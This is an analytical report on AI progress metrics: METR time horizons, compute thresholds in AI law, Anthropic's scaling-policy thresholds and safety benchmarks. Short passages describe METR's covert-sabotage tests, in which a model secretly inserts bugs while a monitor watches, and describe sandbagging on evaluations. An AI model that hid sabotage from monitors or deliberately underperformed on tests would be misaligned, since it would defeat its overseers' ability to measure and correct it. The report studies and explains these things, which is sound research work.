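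The remaining objection is that employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. If one task in ten were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon would then fall from 25 minutes to about 11, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 104. If one task in five were impossible, no model could reach 80%, and every model's 80% horizon would be zero.

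The objection could therefore explain a little of the gap or nearly all of it, depending on a proportion that is hard to establish from outside. It is at least a good reason to look at the 50% horizon as well. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours at OpenAI, if that figure and Naam's describe the same kind of work. This is far below 27 hours, but it sounds much more impressive than the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 11 times the 80% horizon here, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, so task length predicts an agent's success less well in real work than in METR's suite.

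Naam is probably right that horizons on METR's tasks greatly exceed those on everyday research work. Some of the evidence for this depends on neither the Epoch index nor 80% success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The claim that real-world progress is also much slower has weaker support, because it rests on a few months of data. METR's measure could be wrong by a constant factor of 25 and still give the right doubling time, just as a constant error in the human times wouldn't change the doubling time.

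Comparable data from Anthropic would help settle whether its models are an exception. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

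## Have headline numbers led investors and governments to fear the right things?

METR's founders set it up in 2023 to help the public and policymakers judge the pace of AI progress. Investors have turned out to be among its most attentive readers. A *New York Times* profile from April 2026, which also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, describes METR's time-horizon chart as an obsession on Wall Street as well as among AI researchers. According to the profile, it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart, made by a non-profit with 30 staff, is "holding up the global stock market".

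### Investors

The profile also links the chart to hundreds of billions of dollars that it says companies spent on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve going. Much of that spending came before the chart existed. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested more than $200 billion in 2024. The profile also says that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments, but it names no company that did so because of a METR result.

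Better evidence comes from a January 2026 essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia. They wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks, citing METR's seven-month doubling time. Venture capitalists copy one another, so an endorsement from such a famous firm probably brought some money into agents. But the essay doesn't show that Sequoia made any particular investment because of METR's chart.

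Revenue also gave investors a simpler reason to invest, and those who knew of it had little need for METR's figure. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario by a small group called the AI Futures Project, appeared in April 2025, two weeks after METR's paper. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research at a leading company, and superintelligence follows in 2027. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

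Counting citations would badly overstate the chart's influence on AI 2027. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* acknowledges that it draws heavily on METR's report, and one of its methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a "superhuman coder". But the group behind the scenario has since explained that it had formed its views and nearly finished writing before METR published anything, and one member recalled finding the chart slightly reassuring. The chart did give readers a reason to believe the forecast.

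The group did base its later revisions on the chart. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The four main reasons Kokotajlo and colleagues list all concern METR's time horizon or how long that horizon would have to be for an automated coder.

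A rough calculation shows how sensitive such dates are. If the horizon is now $h$, the required horizon is $H$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$t = d \log_2(H/h).$$

Suppose the best 80% horizon is one hour and an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. Getting there takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at his new estimate of four. He also cut the requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which brings the date forward another six months. The group's actual model gives earlier dates because it allows for accelerating progress. Still, a change in slope that is barely visible on the chart can move the forecast by a year and a half.

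Nobody knows what horizon $H$ would correspond to an automated coder. By August the group considered this a "huge" weakness, since perhaps no finite horizon does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

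In November, attention shifted to a different METR estimate, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this estimate the biggest single influence on their new forecast. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they consider a pause or slowdown incredibly urgent.

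This is a lot to rest on one estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's share of the acceleration would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, close to the 1.2 that one version of the forecast assumes for May. The group may well be right about the urgency, but a reader who remembers only "twice as fast" will be far more certain than METR was.

### Governments

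Governments learn about the horizon mainly through the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with the backing of some 30 countries. According to *AI Safety* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the report's summary, the second edition states that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure is close to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes and well below its 50% horizon of over two hours, so the report seems to have given governments the more cautious number.

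The safety report also extrapolated from the slower trend, a seven-month doubling time, and suggested that AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. From 25 minutes in August 2025, that trend reaches five hours in about September 2027. Judging from the 50% horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported, the best public models probably had an 80% horizon of about five hours by November 2026, so a government that planned by the report would have been most of a year behind.

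Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also produces its own time horizons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, written partly for other governments, at first put the doubling time in some areas at eight months. AISI later estimated 4.1 to 5.0 months for hacking tasks, depending on which model it left out, before counting Anthropic's Mythos. It compared this with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. The agreement is useful because AISI ran its own tests, although both bodies mostly use tasks with clear right answers.

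AISI's use of METR's units is the clearest official response to the chart, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among the intended users of its testing software. These are decisions about what to measure, but it is much harder to find a law or budget that a government changed because of the horizon.

### How people misread the chart

*MIT Technology Review* called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI" early in 2026. Apart from mistaking the hours for how long a model works, people most often treat a 50% chance of success as reliability, although an agent that fails half the time is not reliable in the usual sense. The *New York Times* profile describes the horizon as the length of task an agent can complete "reliably", and Grady and Huang used the same word.

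People also apply the chart to jobs, although METR itself warns that most jobs tend to involve dealing with other people.

Even careful writers have trouble with the units in METR's time-horizon chart. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, suggests that an official with time for only one indicator should arguably track this one. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, it projects that AI will manage a week's work by 2028, a month's by 2029 and a year's by 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time if a week means 168 hours, but METR counts working hours, and 168 of those are about a month's work for a person. Measured in working hours, the same trend reaches a week's work in early 2027, a month's in spring 2028 and a year's in mid-2030.

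Time horizons of months or years may not mean much. In January, METR (2026) called it "fraught" to speculate about them. Every task in its suite is self-contained, but most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

The magazine returned to the subject in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of that second article, the misreadings stem from the complexity of METR's measures, and the central question is how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work whose success is harder to judge. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

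The chart is therefore better evidence for some fears than for others. Much of AI research is software engineering, so people who worry about AI speeding up its own development are watching roughly the right measure, though they should also ask whether models have good judgment about what to research. Accountants worried about losing their jobs can learn very little from the chart.

### Ajeya Cotra's two forecasts

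The trend can also make people expect too little. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast how long the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then stood at about five hours. A seven-month doubling time would turn that into

$$5 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 16 \text{ hours}.$$

Progress had recently looked faster, so Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By 5 March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

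She had reasons beyond that one noisy estimate. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents given very precise instructions had also written a C compiler and a web browser, projects that would have taken a person weeks or months.

Cotra also doubted that long tasks are difficult in the same way as short ones. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a year-long one nearly always has several people working on separate parts. If most big projects are collections of tasks lasting a week or two, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.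 But it might work for a surprising number of projects, in which case a forecaster who waits for agents to reach a one-year horizon will wait too long.

The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her March one, so the January forecast now looks less mistaken than it did in March. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, and Cotra had predicted in March that METR would struggle to measure such long horizons at all. If Cotra made a mistake, it was giving too much weight to the slow trend since 2019 when the recent doublings were already faster.

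### Nineteen per cent slower

In July 2025 METR published a number that pushed opinion the other way. Experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The study had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours, on large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

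Sceptics took the trial as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, as The Star recounts. Others wondered how it could be true when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The two results measure different things. Suppose a programmer needs $t$ minutes to do a task alone, and spends $c$ minutes instructing the AI and checking its work, which is good enough with probability $p$. If it isn't, the programmer starts again. The expected time is

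$$T = c + (1-p)\,t,$$

so AI saves time only if $c$ is less than $pt$. With a 60-minute task, 30 minutes of instructing and checking and a 30% chance of usable work, $T$ is 72 minutes, or 20% slower. METR's suite leaves out $c$ altogether. And people who know a project well have a small $t$ and high standards, so they gain less from AI than the newcomers whose times METR uses for its horizons.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence about cause and effect than a survey, but the trial covered only 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and its result soon went out of date. METR's follow-up of February 2026 found that programmers from the first trial were now about 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and new recruits 1.04 times. Both results were consistent with no effect. The profile reported only the higher one, as a speed-up of about 20%. METR thought both figures were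 too low because, as Lifland and colleagues explain, people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, since few of them wanted to do half their tasks without it.

The most durable finding of METR's trial is probably that programmers misjudged their own speed. Forecasters still rely on such judgments. Lifland and colleagues use surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, four times as fast. METR's programmers believed AI was giving them roughly the first of these speed-ups while it was slowing them down. Lifland and colleagues expect that employees exaggerate, but argue that the trend holds if they exaggerate by a steady amount. Kokotajlo himself estimated that the speed-up in August was only twofold.

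### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% amid panic over the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if a good model cost less than $6 million to train, American companies would need far fewer chips.

DeepSeek's technical report had calculated the cost openly. Training took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

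$$2.788 \text{ million} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}.$$

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" said plainly that its training cost estimate left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The estimate also left out salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. It covered only V3, but the model that caused the alarm was R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further.

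Many commentators nevertheless compared the figure with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending each year on data centres, which also serve customers and support research. The cost of another training run would have been a fairer comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that week that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which suggests it cost several times as much as DeepSeek's model, not several thousand times. Amodei had an interest in playing down a rival, but even if his figure was right, DeepSeek's achievement was impressive.

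The number probably didn't cause the fall by itself, because DeepSeek had published it in late December and the market hardly reacted for a month. R1 came out on 20 January, and by the 27th DeepSeek's app was the most popular free one in Apple's American store. The cost gave investors a simple reason to think the app's success was bad for Nvidia. That reasoning was mostly wrong, at least for the next few years, because AI companies used cheaper training to train more and kept buying chips. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

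A government worried about Chinese competition had better reason for concern than Nvidia's shareholders did, because R1 was close to the best American models. But it could have learned that from R1's performance, without knowing what V3 cost.

### Problems without a number

It is easier to see what these numbers made people worry about than what they made people overlook, but judgment is a fairly clear example of something overlooked. A model's ability to choose worthwhile experiments matters a great deal to whether AI can take over AI research, but METR grades that ability in words, which don't give a doubling time.

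Deception is also hard to capture in a headline number. METR has begun to test what it calls covert capabilities. It gives a model an ordinary task and a secret instruction, such as inserting a subtle bug into the code, while a second model monitors it for misbehavior. The results depend on the monitor as well as the model being tested, so they don't form a single, steadily rising line. The *New York Times* profile covers this work only near the end, after a long discussion of the time horizon, although secret sabotage is at least as alarming as fast programming.

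Other problems went untested until they caused harm. OpenAI, for example, was not specifically measuring flattery when it released the GPT-4o update that encouraged some users who seemed unwell.

This doesn't prove that a number would have drawn attention to deception, which is also harder to explain than programming and which investors have less to gain from understanding. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed caused alarm even though its range was very wide and most of the best evidence was blacked out. So a number doesn't have to be precise to frighten people, though it does seem to help if it fits in a headline.

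### Who gains from publishing the horizon?

Some people in AI safety think METR's chart has done more harm than good. In their view, it is most useful to AI companies, investors and suppliers, who can act on it by building or buying more, while the public bears the risk. Most people who care about the question already know roughly what AI can do because they use it. So if a famous venture capital firm treats the chart as the best reason to invest in more capable agents, the chart would have to be very valuable as a warning to make up for that.

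METR's trend is also compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind their competitors if they didn't keep pace with it. AI companies might come to treat a four-month doubling time in the same way, as the law schools treated their rankings. For AI, this is still mostly conjecture. METR measured the first six years of the trend after the fact, so the chart can't have caused them. The doubling time has shortened since, but the faster trend began in 2024, before the chart existed, and developers had found by then that training models to reason at length worked very well.

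The reply is that governments need evidence early enough to prepare. This would be more convincing if they had clearly acted on the evidence. Still, at least one government took the measurement seriously enough to repeat it, through AISI. A government is also more likely than an investor to care about harm to people who own no shares in AI.

The critics are probably right that investors used the chart faster than the public did. But keeping it private would have done little to slow the industry, because OpenAI and Google measure their models on their own employees' work, and investors can read revenue figures. Governments and the public had far fewer substitutes for the chart.

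## Which numbers have been written into AI law and company safety rules?

Legislators who wanted a number for AI law mostly chose training compute, the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. The largest models need more than $10^{25}$ of these operations, or ten million billion billion.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, researchers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb,

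$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. To learn from the token, it then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. That takes about four more.

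Meta published both numbers for the largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

The calculation is harder for DeepSeek-V3 because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give a figure 18 times too high.

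Computing operations can also be counted from hardware use. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours imply an average of about 330 trillion useful operations per second per chip, which is believable for an H800.

### Four laws and two thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$ | Tell the government about training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
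| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Publish reports on new models, report serious safety incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Due to take effect January 2027 |

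President Biden's order came first, in October 2023. No model was then known to have reached its threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$. The order set a much lower threshold, $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California and New York kept the higher threshold.

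Both states also added a test of company size. California reserves its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature passed a bill that also covered some models trained on a larger model's answers, and the governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The EU's threshold, by contrast, creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model passes $10^{25}$ operations has two weeks to notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. The Act gave the Commission power to fine the developers of these models from August 2026.

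Llama 3.1's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American ones. DeepSeek-V3's was below all of them.

### The case for compute, and Sara Hooker's objections

Compute has a great advantage over any test of ability because developers know it in advance. They have to book the chips months ahead, whereas they can't run a benchmark until the model exists. The figure is also hard to dispute, since the two ways of counting it should roughly agree. Among models of the same period and design, those trained with more compute have quite reliably been more capable.

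The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations also spares small developers. At DeepSeek's chip speed and its assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that much computation would cost about $170 million, more than universities and most start-ups can spend. Companies also have less reason to game the threshold than to game a benchmark, because training less to stay under it will probably give them a worse model.

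Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research laboratory, made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any fixed number will soon be wrong. Cohere mostly built smaller models than its rivals did, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

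Better algorithms are the main reason. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a performance that took $10^{26}$ operations in late 2023 would three years later take

$$10^{26} \times 2^{-36/8} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{24},$$

which is less than half the European threshold. The uncertainty on the eight months is large, but even a halving time of a year would cut the requirement by a factor of eight.

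Distillation, or training a small model on a large one's answers, has a similar effect because the small model gains some of the large one's ability without most of the compute. Developers can also use more compute when the model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. Hooker suggested that governments should at least adjust the threshold as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

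A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, including ordinary ones. When EU negotiators settled on $10^{25}$ FLOP in December 2023, only one or two models had reached that level. By June 2025, Epoch had identified over 30 that it believed were above it.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that compute doesn't have to measure risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that a threshold should serve as a first filter, picking out models to examine more closely with better tools. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch ordinary models, because a needless examination costs a rich developer fairly little. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, since the filter doesn't flag models below the threshold. The argument is more convincing for the EU's rules than for California's, because the European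 Commission can partly fix this problem by designating smaller models. California has to change its legal definition, and a state department must recommend updates every year.

### Have the thresholds changed what developers do?

The laws have changed some disclosures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, which it would have had no reason to write otherwise. But the leading developers were publishing safety policies before any of these laws took effect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The companies influenced legislators at least as much as the reverse. The choice of $10^{26}$ probably mattered very little here, because any plausible threshold would have covered the same few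 companies.

There is no good public evidence that a developer made a model smaller, or stopped a training run early, to stay under a threshold. Economists look for similar behaviour in tax records by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. A cluster of models at $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just below the $10^{26}$ threshold, would likewise suggest avoidance. But developers now rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to reveal a cluster. A company that did hold back would also be unlikely to announce it. The more natural guess is that the leading companies haven't held back, because the legal duties are a small burden compared with having a weaker model than their competitors.

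### Benchmarks in European law

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. The list includes compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and "benchmarks and evaluations" of the model's capabilities. It also includes the model's reach, and the model's impact is presumed to be high if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Benchmarks have no numerical threshold, unlike compute and business users.

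Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's research centre but wrote in a personal capacity, found roles for benchmarks in several other parts of the Act. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will probably rely on them to show that a system is accurate, robust and secure. Under the Act, two advisory bodies are also expected to help develop new benchmarks.

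One review examined whether benchmarks are reliable enough to use in law and safety rules, drawing on about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking. It found many faults. It is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom a dataset was made, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in benchmarks that the field treats as the best available. The review concludes that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test.

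The review started with well-cited critical papers, followed citations in both directions, and left out most papers whose main purpose was to propose a new benchmark. That is a sensible way to collect complaints, but it can't show how common the faults are or how many benchmarks work well enough for a regulator's purposes.

Still, the review suggests that leaving a pass mark out of Annex XIII was wise. A flawed benchmark does much less damage as one of seven considerations than as a cutoff. If the Act had set a pass mark of 85% on MMLU in 2023, the rule would have covered only GPT-4 at first and nearly every leading model within two years.

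Companies usually want high scores to announce at a model's launch, but they also have a reason to want low ones when a high score brings legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which developers could deliberately make a model underperform on a test, a practice known as sandbagging. Launch announcements offer some protection against this, since it is awkward for a company to advertise a model as highly capable while telling the Commission otherwise.

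### Capability thresholds in company rules

AI companies have set their own thresholds based on what a model can do. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, the policy defined capability levels with precautions for each, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level.

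Anthropic had trouble meeting the policy's first numerical requirements. Its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The policy also required a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In one domain the tests weren't designed to establish that margin, so Anthropic relied on rough predictions.

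By February 2026 the difficulty was more serious. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company liked. In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's first Risk Report, which the rewritten policy requires. METR thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that a survey of how staff used the model was little evidence of the overall risk.

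Two weeks after that concession about Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but every developer can make it, and it leaves the thresholds with much less force than they had in 2023.

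### What does "double the rate of progress" mean?

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

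Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one, or

$$9 \times 9 = 81.$$

An earlier wording could have been read as doubling researchers' productivity, which is a far weaker condition, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra's own range for algorithmic progress is two to three times the normal rate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour is roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so researchers would have to work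 four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because programmers misjudged their own speed in METR's 2025 trial, and Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The factor of two is somewhat arbitrary. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI defined its highest threshold for self-improvement partly as a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months.

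### METR's factor of two

The threshold became a practical question on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

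Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. But it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025 than a year later.

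These numbers don't establish whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two, because the confidence interval extends well below and well above it. The index also covers well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation, so construct validity is a problem even if the arithmetic is correct.

Readers also have to trust METR. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is legitimate, and a safety organisation ought to share it. But Bot Mutiny reports that the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check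 on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Even the unredacted measurement depends on models that the public can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

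On the day of publication, Scripps News (2026) ran an Associated Press story titled *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its summary describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and wanted Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

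Anthropic's own account had been changing too. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August Risk Report. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

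Describing 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2" was poor communication, though it may have been literally true, because a reader would reasonably have pictured something like 1.5. A sharp threshold encourages this kind of wording, since the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 is meaningless as a measurement but determines which side of the rule a company is on.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. In an assessment published the day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects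 as well as one it has observed.

METR's number may not have driven the decision, since Anthropic had already warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and its chief executive had called for an industry slowdown in September. The consequences are milder than a pause. At this threshold Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review. It had started some of this work months earlier.

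## Do the scores used to report safety measure safety?

Risk reports like Anthropic's depend heavily on tests, and so do companies' claims that a new model is safer than the last. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many common safety benchmarks measure something that a bigger model would not improve anyway. They concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined make it easy to present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which they call "safetywashing".

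### Separating safety from capability

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. Model $i$'s capability score is

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij},$$

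where $z_{ij}$ is its rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so this single number accounts for about 71% of the variation.

Next they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using the Spearman correlation. This is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If five models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 0.8. Where necessary, they reversed the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

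| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
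| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

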